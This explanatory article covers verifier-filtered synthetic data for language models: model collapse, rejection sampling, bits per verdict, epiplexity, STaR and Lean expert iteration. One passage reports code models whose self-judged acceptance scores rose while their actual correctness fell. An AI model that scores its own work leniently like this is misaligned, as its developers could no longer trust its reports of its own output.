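# Synthetic Data Checked by Verifiers and Environments: How Far It Escapes the Human Text Distribution

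## The limit on synthetic data and the loop that loosens it

A large language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Engineers build it mainly by pretraining, in which they adjust its parameters until its probabilities fit a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Synthetic data is training material produced by a model or another program instead of a person. Developers want it because they need more and more text, and a model can produce text far more cheaply than people can. Meta pretrained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). Whether the next model learns anything from synthetic text depends on what developers do with that text between generating it and training on it.

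### What a model takes from human text

In pretraining, a model learns the human text distribution, meaning which words follow which others in human writing, and how often. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, assume that fixed probabilities govern how people write, and they treat a language model as a statistical estimate of those probabilities from a finite sample. In their simplified version, the best estimate comes from counting. If a phrase occurs 1,000 times in the training text and the word "blue" follows it 300 times, the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.3. Real models also apply what they learn from one phrase to similar ones, so they can continue sentences that nobody has written before, but pretraining still teaches them to match the human text distribution.

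A model that learns this pattern also learns a lot about the world, because people write about the world, but its knowledge is second-hand. If most writers repeat a mistake, a model that fits their text well will repeat it too. The text also holds at best indirect evidence of whether a particular program works if nobody has ever recorded the answer.

### Why retraining on samples adds nothing

If a second model is trained on text sampled from a first, with each token drawn according to the first model's own probabilities, then with unlimited samples and perfect training the second model is a copy of the first. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, apply this to programs. Training on every generated sample teaches the next model to imitate the current one, without favoring code that runs.

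With a limited number of samples, the copy is worse than the original. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of rolling a fair die ten times, then reweighting it so that its probabilities match those ten rolls. If no 2 came up, the new die never shows a 2, and neither does any die fitted to its rolls. Ten rolls of a fair die miss the 2 about 16% of the time, and they miss at least one of the six faces about 73% of the time.

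Bakshi and Chakraborty show that if every round draws the same number of samples, n, from the latest model and trains only on those, the expected squared error climbs towards n times the first model's error. For the die with ten rolls a round, it climbs from about 0.08 towards about 0.83, which is the error of a die that always lands on one face, picked at random at the start. Larger samples slow the climb, but no sample size brings the error below its starting point. Bakshi and Chakraborty also prove a more general result for a broad class of error measures. If the second dataset is independent of the truth given the first, and the rule that generated the second is known, then for any estimate based on the second dataset, there is one based on the first that is at least as good.

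*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the data processing inequality, which expresses the same limit in information theory, to synthetic data. If W is the source of interest, X is the data collected from it, and Y is anything computed from X, then I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W), where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing X, with or without randomness, cannot make it reveal more about W, so text sampled from a model that learned from X reveals no more about W than X does.

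A model may still get better at some tasks by training on its own output. It may give a reasonable probability to correct answers that it seldom outputs. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes this "hidden knowledge" as the dominant hypothesis for why self-training without outside feedback might help. Such training makes knowledge easier to access, but the model must already have it.

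The cumulative damage from repeated retraining is called model collapse. The standard historical source is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). It distinguishes an early stage, where the model loses rare cases, from a late one, where its output bears little resemblance to the original data. It attributes the collapse to finite samples, networks that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training procedures. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small Meta model, OPT-125m, on real text, used it to generate the same amount of artificial text, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

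Later work made model collapse look much less inevitable by showing that keeping real data in training slows or stops the decline. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that small language models did not deteriorate when each round's synthetic stories were added to the original ones instead of replacing them, though image models still got slowly worse. Schaeffer and colleagues add that many prominent collapse results assume developers discard all earlier data after every round, which no one does in practice. Researchers still disagree somewhat about how much real data is needed. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, derive a larger required share of fresh human data than earlier analysis implied.

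But a model can stop getting worse without learning anything new. In Bakshi and Chakraborty's analysis, keeping all the old data and adding a fixed number of new samples each round limits the long-run error to at most about 2.6 times the original. That is better than n times, but it is still no improvement on the first model. Improvement requires new information, which reusing old real data doesn't provide. In their setting, that means more human text. Checking the synthetic data can supply another kind of new information.

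### The loop

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, call the alternative "generate-verify-retrain". It needs a starting model, a supply of problems and a verifier. The starting model, or generator, produces candidate answers, the verifier accepts, rejects or scores them, and the model then trains on the accepted answers. The verifier can be any procedure outside the generator that does this checking.

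Suppose an engineer asks the starting model, which has seen plenty of code in pretraining, to write a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the same numbers from smallest to largest. The engineer samples the model eight times and gets eight different programs, three of which work. Of the other five, one contains a typing error and does not run, one sorts from largest to smallest, one drops repeated numbers, one compares numbers as if they were words (so 10 comes before 9), and one crashes on an empty list.

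The verifier runs each program on a few test inputs, such as [3, 1, 2], [10, 9], [5, 5, 1] and the empty list. It checks that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, and that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input, each the same number of times. Without the second check, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. On these inputs, all five faulty programs fail and the three good ones pass. The code interpreter that runs the programs is an environment, a system that responds to what a model does. Other environments include proof assistants, games and laboratories.

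Rejection sampling means drawing many candidates and keeping only those that the verifier accepts. It raises the share of correct programs, here from three in eight to all of those kept, but it cannot add a program that the generator never wrote. If all eight had failed, this problem would have contributed no training data in this round.

To update the model, the engineer can simply train it on the problem paired with the three accepted programs, as if a person had written them. This makes working programs more probable for similar requests. A common alternative is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses the result of the check as a reward, so training can also make programs like the failed ones less probable. With either method, the engineer then gives the updated model the next batch of problems, and no person has to read the programs.

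A model may not be able to pick out its own best answers, which is one reason to build a separate verifier. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices (characteristic numbers that a computer can calculate exactly enough to grade the answers). The model's default answer fell within 1% of the truth on 20.2% of test cases. When it produced 50 candidates for each case, at least one was that accurate 60.4% of the time. But when the experimenters used the model's own probabilities to pick among the 50, accuracy was 19.2%, slightly lower than for the default answer.

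Self-review can also drift. Song and colleagues repeatedly retrained code models on their own programs, using different rules to select which programs to train on. When the model itself judged each program pass or fail, its acceptance scores rose over the rounds while the correctness of its code fell. A fixed outside check does not become more lenient as the generator gets worse, but it also has to test the property the developer wants. The outside checks in this study tested whether a program compiled and met some general quality rules, and every version of the loop still ended below its starting point. That seems unsurprising, since the program that sorts backwards in the sorting example would also compile.

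### What "partial exception" means

Data from this loop is an exception to the limit on synthetic data in that which examples enter the training set depends on facts that the human text does not contain. Suppose the text stayed the same but the interpreter treated "less than" as "greater than". The same starting model would print the same eight programs, but the verifier would accept different ones. Without the verifier, the samples used for training would not change. Bakshi and Chakraborty's theorem does not apply to the checked data because the new dataset is no longer independent of the truth given the old one.

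Here, "facts that the human text does not contain" means facts that nobody wrote down and that the model cannot reliably derive from what people did write. The second condition matters for programs and proofs. A program's behavior follows from its code and the written definition of its programming language, so an observer with unlimited computing power could work out every verdict in advance and would learn nothing from running the tests. Finzi and colleagues argue that this is the wrong observer to consider. Their example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess using only the rules and a learning procedure, with no human games. By the standard measures it gained almost no information, which they say "is clearly missing the mark". For a learner with limited computing power, carrying out a computation can create information. Laboratory measurements can meet a stricter standard,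 because some of their results cannot be derived from anything on record, even with unlimited computing power.

More human text improves a model's estimate of how people write. Test results give no information about that, and training on them deliberately moves the model away from the human text distribution and towards programs that pass, even where most people would have written a faulty one. Whether a program that passes also works depends on the verifier. Yi and colleagues show in a simple statistical model that a biased verifier eventually transmits its bias.

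The exception is partial because the starting model, the problems and the verifier may all still come from people, as they do in the sorting example. The generator could write plausible programs only because it had learned from human code. People also chose sorting as the task, wrote the two conditions, picked the test lists and designed the programming language. Only the results of running these particular programs on those lists did not come from people.

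The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between where the feedback comes from and who determines the tasks and environments. It points out that automatic scoring does not by itself remove human supervision. If an expert has to write a reference answer for every new problem, people still limit how much the model can practise, even though a program does the marking. People have less to do when the same check can be reused. For example, the two conditions for a sorted list apply to any list and any program meant to sort it, so they only have to be written once.

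## How much information a verdict adds, and of what kind

In the sorting example, the interpreter's verdicts determined which programs entered the training data. The effect of this filtering depends on how often the model was already right. If seven of every eight programs had worked, dropping the eighth would have changed the data little. If only one in a thousand had worked, the accepted programs would have looked almost nothing like the model's usual output.

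### What filtering does to the model's probabilities

Let x be a problem, y a candidate answer, and p(y|x) the probability that the generator produces y for that problem. Let V(x,y) be 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 if it rejects it. The pass rate Z(x) is the probability that one sampled candidate passes, so it equals the combined probability of all the answers that the verifier would accept:

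Z(x) = Σ p(y|x) V(x,y), summed over every possible y

Rejection sampling discards the rejected answers and keeps the others in the proportions in which the generator produced them. The probabilities of the accepted answers add up to Z(x), not to 1, so dividing by Z(x) turns them back into a proper distribution:

q(y|x) = p(y|x) V(x,y) / Z(x)

If the pass rate for the sorting problem is exactly three in eight, filtering makes every working program 8/3 times as probable and reduces the probability of every faulty one to zero. A working program that the model wrote twice as often as another is still twice as common after filtering. A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't favor the shorter or clearer of two passing programs.

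The usual measure of how far q has moved from p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log2(q/p) over answers drawn from q. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Here the average is easy to take, because q/p equals 1/Z(x) for every accepted answer:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y|x) log2(q(y|x) / p(y|x)) = log2(1/Z(x))

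In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) arrive at the same distribution while studying how to make a model's output always satisfy some condition. They show that q is the closest distribution to p that contains only accepted answers. For any such distribution r, KL(r‖p) equals KL(r‖q) plus log2(1/Z), and KL(r‖q) is zero only if r is the same as q. So log2(1/Z) is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that makes the generator always pass.

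A model trained on the accepted answers usually gets only part of the way to q. Kim and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning never reduces the probability of any output to zero. They also prove that a fast verifier can define a q that no fast model can match exactly, assuming that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no quick method of solution). For example, a model might write a hard puzzle followed by a guess at its solution, which a verifier then checks. A model that matched q exactly would give positive probability only to puzzles followed by correct solutions. One could then tell from its probabilities which puzzles have a solution, which no fast method can determine for puzzles this hard.

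### Bits per verdict

At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, an accepted answer carries log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. But the model has to produce 1,000 candidates on average to get one, and nearly all the verdicts along the way are rejections that anyone would have expected. The average information per verdict is the entropy of the pass-or-fail outcome:

H(Z) = Z log2(1/Z) + (1 − Z) log2(1/(1 − Z))

| Pass rate | Bits in an acceptance | Bits in a rejection | Average bits per verdict | Average samples per acceptance |
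|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 in 8 | 1.4 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 0.0000014 | 0.000021 | 1,000,000 |

The two ways of counting agree. A thousand verdicts at an average of 0.0114 bits each give 11.4 bits, about 10 from the one acceptance and the other 1.4 from the 999 rejections. A rarer success gives more information, but not enough to make up for the extra attempts it takes, so the average information per verdict is highest when half the attempts pass.

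These figures are upper limits because they assume that the learner knows the pass rate but can't predict which candidates will pass. If a model can already tell that a program contains a typing error, the rejection adds little. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that popular reinforcement learning methods compare several answers to the same problem, so the signal can vanish when all of them pass or all of them fail.

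Pretraining provides far more bits per token than pass-or-fail verdicts do. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model receives about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a single pass or fail. On software tasks that take a person an hour or more, the essay's guess is that an attempt may run to a million tokens.

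The total information from verdicts is also small. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates it for two cases. In one of the company's own experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 math problems 32 times each, which at one bit per attempt gives about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, trained on 5.3 million attempts, so its verdicts held at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, pretraining on ten trillion tokens would provide nearly six million times as much.

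In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how little a model needs to store to benefit from reinforcement learning. They argue that the model's own attempts contain no useful signal without rewards, so k attempts at a problem supply at most k bits. They froze the 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used reinforcement learning to train only 13 added parameters, which take up 26 bytes. They report that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 parameters to imitate written solutions raised it to only 83%.

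The size of that gain is uncertain, because their results table also includes another group's baseline of 88.2% for the untrained model. In the same table, the average over six math benchmarks rises from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the way to the 55.2% reached by training all the parameters. Whatever the size of the gain, 26 bytes cannot hold much mathematics, so most of the ability must have been in the model already. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

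A speculative blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), argues that a few bits of reward can improve a model so much because most of the bits in pretraining serve the wrong objective. Predicting the exact wording of a stranger's comment has little to do with solving a math problem, whereas every bit of a correct reward concerns success at the task. This seems right as far as it goes, and it means that bit counts alone can't rank the two kinds of training. But the post also concedes that a few well-aimed bits can only close a small gap in ability. They can improve a model that already solves some of the problems, but they can't teach it a language from scratch.

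Some of the improvement may not come from the verdicts. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the verifier with a coin flip, so the reward contained no information about which answers were correct. They did this with versions of OLMo-2, an open model, saved at different points in its training, and tested each on newly generated arithmetic problems. The version saved at the end of the main pretraining stage started at 2.5%. Correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 percentage points, and random rewards by only 4.3. The next saved version had trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more task-focused text and started at 13.5%. Random rewards alone raised its score by an average of 26.8 points, mostly because four of the eight runs made very large gains.

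Across twelve versions from that later stage, the average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Still, a better score after training against a verifier doesn't show how much the model learned from the verdicts. The verdicts clearly mattered for the earlier version, since random rewards achieved so little there. But even a large gain in the later version could have come partly from the model making better use of what it already knew.

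### Richer feedback than pass or fail

A verifier can return more than one bit. In the sorting example, the engineer could record each of the four test results separately. The program with the typing error fails all four tests. The one that sorts backwards passes only on the empty list, and each of the other three faulty programs fails on a different single list. The results therefore distinguish all five faults from one another and from the working programs. If the model writes the eight programs equally often, the four results together carry 2.4 bits on average, compared with 0.95 for a single pass-or-fail verdict.

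An error message can add the line where the program stopped, and an execution trace can list the value of every variable at each step. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose small kernel checks every step of a formal proof, also reports what remains to be proved. If a model uses induction to prove a statement about all whole numbers, Lean shows that it must still prove the statement for zero and prove it for n + 1 assuming it holds for n. Lean also rejects an invalid step as soon as the model tries it, so the model doesn't have to finish the proof to learn that the step failed.

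This kind of feedback can greatly shorten a search. Suppose a proof has ten steps, each step has eight plausible options, and only one combination works. There are 8^10 combinations, or about 1.07 billion, so identifying the right one takes 30 bits. *Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) shows that if all the combinations are equally likely and the verifier judges only complete answers, guaranteeing success takes 2^30 − 1 checks. Each well-chosen bit of extra information halves that number. If a checker could confirm each step separately, seven checks per step would be enough, or 70 in all. Lean falls between these two cases because it rejects invalid steps immediately but accepts many valid steps that don't lead to a proof.

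Yueksel also explains why a correct verdict can be worth more than its one bit. When an exact verifier accepts a complete proof, the learner already has the proof and can use it or train on it, whereas a player who hears "yes" in twenty questions still has to work out the answer.

A feedback channel can deliver much less new information than its capacity allows. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) compares a score from 1 to 10, which carries at most 3.3 bits, with training that gives the model a target for every token of its answer. For an answer of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, those targets could carry about 17,600 bits. But they come from a teacher model, and the only outside signal is a coach's written advice, so most of the 17,600 bits could restate what the models already contain. The coach is also a language model, so its advice may contain nothing from outside human text either. An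 error message from a code interpreter may be much shorter, but it depends on what happened when the program ran.

Agrawal and colleagues describe a common way to train on such feedback. The developer runs the same model twice, once as a student that is given only the problem, and once as a teacher that is also given the error message or a correct solution. Training then moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the student learns to work without the hint. They prove that some standard versions of this method can make the student worse even when the teacher is better. Their example has three possible actions: excellent, mediocre and bad. The teacher gives the mediocre action much less probability than the student does, and correcting that difference can shift some of the student's probability to the bad action. Their own version measures the mismatch differently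 and avoids this problem under certain assumptions. It outperformed pass-or-fail training on scientific questions, programming and hard math.

### The objection from the data processing inequality

This counting treats a verdict as uncertain, which may not be right. A proof checker such as Lean is a short deterministic program, so its verdict follows entirely from the proof and the rules. In Shannon's theory, which measures uncertainty about random outcomes, anything that follows with certainty from what an observer already has carries no information, so H(V | x, y) = 0. Mao and colleagues make the same point about math problems in general. If the question X has exactly one correct answer Y, then H(Y|X) = 0, and the answer is in a sense already in the question.

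The data processing inequality turns this into an objection to the whole loop, because processing data cannot add information about their source. The inequality applies in full if the data include the problems and the checker's code as well as the model's training text, since every accepted proof is then computed from those data, with some random sampling. Checked data can seem to escape it if only the training text is counted, because the verdicts also depend on the interpreter or the proof checker.

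Kolmogorov's theory gives a similar result without any probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For any computable function f, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where c is a constant. For example, instead of sending a colleague a million accepted proofs, someone could send the starting model, the problems, the checker, the random seed, and a short script to run the loop. The colleague could then recreate every proof exactly. A colleague who already had the model and the problems would need only the checker, the seed, and the script, however many proofs the loop had produced.

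Both results are correct, but the figure of zero holds only for an observer with unlimited computing power. By the same standard, mathematicians would learn nothing from proving theorems, since every theorem follows from the axioms. An observer who has not worked out which of a thousand attempts will pass still gets about ten bits when the verifier accepts one.

### Information for a learner with limited computing power

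Finzi and colleagues build the difference between these observers into the definition of information. Their starting point is compression. A description of some data can have two parts, a program that captures the patterns and a list of whatever details the program fails to predict. A longer program may shorten the list, and the best description keeps the total as short as possible. They add the requirement that the program must finish within a time limit T. For data X, the best program is

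P* = the program P that runs within T and minimizes |P| + E[log2(1/P(X))]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability that it assigns to the data, and E is an average over the possible data. The two parts of the best description then get separate names:

- Epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can find in the data.
- Time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log2(1/P*(X))], is the amount that still looks random to that observer.

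A long run of fair coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts the flips better than a tiny one that assigns every sequence the same probability. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Data with high epiplexity need a long program to capture their patterns, and a model trained on the data learns roughly that program.

Under this definition, a deterministic computation can create information. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits, which no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. By Shannon's measure, the string contains only k bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is nearly n bits for an observer limited to efficient programs. Its epiplexity is close to constant, though, so the new information is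 almost all noise. Computation therefore does not always produce something that a model can learn.

They present the theory as an answer to three paradoxes, each a mathematical result that seems to conflict with practice. One is the data processing objection. Deterministic processing cannot increase information, yet synthetic data improves models.

Another paradox is that the order of data affects what a model learns from it. For an observer with unlimited computing power, the total information in two pieces of data is the same whichever comes first. In practice, it is easy to multiply two large primes and very hard to recover them from their product. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games with either the moves or the final board position first. Putting the board first made the moves harder to predict, but given enough computing power the models learned more structure.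 After further training, these models judged which player was ahead more accurately than the others, though they were no better at chess puzzles. Verified data can exploit a similar asymmetry, since checking a finished proof is easy and training on the accepted proofs trains the model in the hard direction, from the problem to the proof.

The remaining paradox is that a model can learn a skill that the process generating its data lacked, even though a model that fits the data perfectly reproduces that process. Predicting a text can require a skill that writing it did not. A crime novelist can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to solve the case. In one test, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities and showed the model only part of the table. The model learned to estimate the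 missing probabilities from the sequence, which the generating program never had to do.

Their clearest experiment on computation uses elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells containing 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight output bits, and there are 256 possible rules. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Each rule had a dataset of 100 million tokens.

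They compared three rules, each eight bits long. Rule 15 sets every cell to the opposite of its left neighbor, so 48 steps simply shift the row. The models learned this quickly, and the data had little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy. With rule 30, the models made no progress, and the final rows were effectively random to them. With rule 54, they kept improving as they trained, and the measured epiplexity was high. Generating the data took the same amount of computation for each rule, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn.

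This is the best reply to the objection, and in principle it also applies to proof checkers. A language model can learn patterns from the results of a computation even if it lacked the compute to derive those patterns itself. Mao and colleagues make a similar distinction with an older measure, predictive V-information. It counts only the information that a chosen family of predictors can use, so further computation can raise it even when Shannon's measure stays the same.

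This kind of information can disappear again as the observer gets more powerful. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues let some models work through the intermediate rows instead of going straight to the last one. Above a certain amount of computing power, this method suddenly worked better and the measured epiplexity fell sharply, probably because the models had found the simple rule. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) similarly notes that a model has a lot to discover when it sees only the prices from a simulated market, but that the epiplexity of those prices can collapse if the model also receives the simulator's code.

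Lean's code is public, so the same worry applies to proofs. It is less serious there, because a model that could apply Lean's rules perfectly on its own could check any proof but would still have to find one. Finding a proof can take far more computation than checking it, so accepted proofs could still be useful training data for a model that needs no help with checking.

Finzi and colleagues are open about the limits of their theory:

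- Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can extract, without regard to whether the structure is useful. High epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.
- Nobody can search through all possible programs, so they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their quicker method rests on a heuristic argument and typically gives values several times higher than their more rigorous one, which takes two to ten times as long.
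- Several of the proofs assume that certain cryptographic functions exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption. Even then, their proof that high-epiplexity data exist guarantees only very slow growth with the size of the data, far below what they measure in practice.

Their experiments also differ from the training loop. They mainly measure cellular automata, symbol sequences, chess games, text, images and video, and do not compare a set of proofs before and after a checker has filtered it. The theory rebuts the argument that checked data must be worthless, but it does not estimate how much a model learns from, say, a million accepted proofs.

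### Computed consequences and measurements

Let R be everything that people have written down so far, including data, definitions and program code, and let V be the verdict on a candidate y. If V can be computed from R and y, then H(V | R, y) = 0, and running the check is informative only to an observer with limited computing power. If V depends on a measurement whose result R and y don't determine, then H(V | R, y) > 0, and even an observer with unlimited computing power would have to make the measurement to learn the verdict.

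Lean's verdict on a proof and the result of running the sorting program on [5, 5, 1] both follow by computation, but whether a newly designed molecule binds to a particular protein has to be measured. Perhaps the answer could be computed from a perfect physical theory and a complete description of the molecule, the protein and their surroundings, but nobody has those on record. The data processing inequality doesn't rule out an information gain here, because the result comes from a new observation and not from processing R. Part of a measurement is usually noise, though, so not all of its bits are information about the world.

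A simulator's output is a computed consequence, though it is easy to mistake for new measurements. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) discusses programs that simulate particle collisions by random sampling, and observes that running one turns implicit structure into a form that a limited learner can use. The output follows from a physical theory, some measured constants and the random numbers, so a million simulated collisions can teach a model what the theory predicts, but they can't show that the theory is wrong. That requires recording real collisions in a detector. Although the constants came from measurements, rerunning the simulator doesn't measure them again.

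The same program can also provide both kinds of result. Its output follows from its code and its input. Its running time on a particular computer depends on the chip, the temperature and whatever else is running, so in practice a developer who rewards fast code has to measure it.

The name "non-human information" fits what a proof checker adds, if "non-human" means that a verdict does not depend on what people believe or have written about the question. In 1644 Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 as a prime number, and the mistake survived for more than two centuries. The number equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. A model trained on eighteenth-century mathematics would probably have repeated Mersenne's error, but multiplying those two factors would have exposed it. People defined multiplication and prime numbers, but their opinions do not affect whether this number is prime.

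But the name also wrongly suggests a source outside human knowledge. People wrote the definition of a prime number, and the factors follow from it. Likewise, every verdict from a proof checker such as Lean follows from rules and definitions that people chose, and a person with a pencil could reach the same verdict given enough time. The novelty is that a machine has done the work and made the result available to a learner that couldn't have done it alone. "Computed consequences" is a more accurate name because it implies that the results follow from rules we already had.

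The term "non-human" fits measurements better than it fits verdicts from proof checkers and code interpreters. People choose what to measure and build the instruments, but the results don't follow from anything people wrote. This limits what a model can learn from proof checkers and code interpreters, however powerful the model becomes. The limit may hardly matter in mathematics and much of programming, because the known rules have far more consequences than anyone will ever work out. It matters a great deal in medicine, where a model could prove theorems in Lean indefinitely without learning whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, because the answer does not follow from Lean's rules.

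## Self-taught reasoning: repeated rounds of sampling, checking and training

One round of filtering only reweights answers the model can already produce, so developers repeat the sampling, checking and training to move further from the model's original output. In self-taught reasoning, they train the model on its own written reasoning, keeping any that leads to an accepted answer.

The loop produces a kind of text that people seldom write. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, point out that textbooks contain advanced proofs but not the full thought process behind them. Their example is a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad about a line that pivots from point to point in a plane. The solution takes a few sentences and is easy to find online, yet only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved it. Almost nothing online explains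 why the more obvious approaches fail, so a model trained to imitate the published solution gets no example of the search that led to it.

### STaR, the original version

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"), started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and with questions that had known answers but no worked solutions. Their procedure has six steps:

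1. Write a prompt containing about ten example questions, each with its reasoning and answer. This is few-shot prompting, and it gets the model to answer new questions in the same style.
2. Add each training question to the prompt in turn, and have the model write its reasoning and an answer.
3. Keep the reasoning if the answer matches the known one.
4. For each question that the model got wrong, try again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new reasoning ends in that answer, keep it and delete the hint, as if the model had managed without one. Zelikman and colleagues call this "rationalization".
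5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new model, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

Without step 4, a question that the model never answers correctly contributes nothing to training, and progress ends when the model stops solving new questions. Working backwards from the answer is easier, but checking the final answer is then a weaker test, because the answer is already in the prompt and the model can repeat it after reasoning that doesn't support it.

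In the arithmetic experiment, GPT-J had to add two numbers of up to five digits, writing down each column and carry. With prompting alone, it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of training with hints raised that to 32%. After 16 rounds, its accuracy over all lengths was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% when it was trained on 10,000 sums with answers but no working. In a further run that added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never trained on.

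The other two tests were CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and the school word problems of GSM8K:

| Method (all with GPT-J) | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting with reasoning | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Training on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the STaR-trained model nearly matched a version of GPT-3 about 30 times as large, which scored 73.0% after training on the answers. The GSM8K scores are very low by current standards, but STaR scored almost twice as high as training on answers alone, using reasoning for only 28.7% of the training questions.

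The verifier in STaR is an answer key, and its independence from human opinion depends on where the key came from. A program can compute the key for addition, but crowdworkers wrote the CommonsenseQA questions. One question asks where Billy might have been while waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The official answer is a train station, though an airport is also among the choices. With a key like this, the loop can find reasoning that people never wrote down, but that reasoning supports answers people had already chosen.

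STaR also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Zelikman and colleagues tried it on the older and smaller GPT-2, which it could not improve even on arithmetic. If the pass rate is practically zero, the first round produces no useful training examples, so the second round starts with the same model. With a capable enough starting model, the method also works on other tasks. Google DeepMind later used a STaR-like loop to train the translator for its proof-finding system AlphaProof.

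### Eight rounds of formal proofs

In mathematics, a proof checker can replace the answer key. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built at OpenAI that needed only the statement of each theorem, because Lean could check any proof the model found. The system used expert iteration, which alternates between searching for solutions and training on the ones found.

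The researchers first trained their 774-million-parameter model on web text and then on proofs from Mathlib, a library of Lean definitions and theorems written mainly by volunteers. To prove a statement, the model proposed several next steps, Lean returned what each valid step left to prove, and a search program continued from the most promising position. After every round, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on the human proofs plus all the distinct proof steps the system had found so far.

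OpenAI's account of the project includes some of the resulting proofs. One shows that ((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!) / n! is a perfect square for every whole number n from 9 upwards. The model proposed n + 1 as the square root, and standard Lean commands confirmed the algebra.

The best-known result is on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems written in formal languages. After eight rounds, the system proved 41.2% of the validation problems with eight attempts at each, compared with 29.3% for the best earlier system. Only about half of that gain came from the rounds of training, because the starting model already scored 35.5%, thanks to other changes such as new pretraining and a longer search. The starting model could also reach 41.2% without further training if it had 64 attempts at each problem instead of eight. On this benchmark, then, eight rounds of training raised the score about as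 much as eight times the sampling did. On the test problems, the final system proved 34.5% with eight attempts and 36.6% with 64.

The case for repeated rounds is stronger in an experiment with synthetic inequalities. Polu and colleagues wrote a program that combined well-known inequalities into harder ones, producing 800 statements at each of seven difficulty levels. They gave the model proofs of 100 easy statements and none at the hardest level. With retraining after each round, the system eventually proved only six of the 800 hardest statements, but it proved none when it kept sampling from the same model without retraining.

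### Why several rounds do more than one filter

Unlike filtering alone, training on the accepted answers to one problem can help the model with a different problem, because the model uses the same parameters for both.

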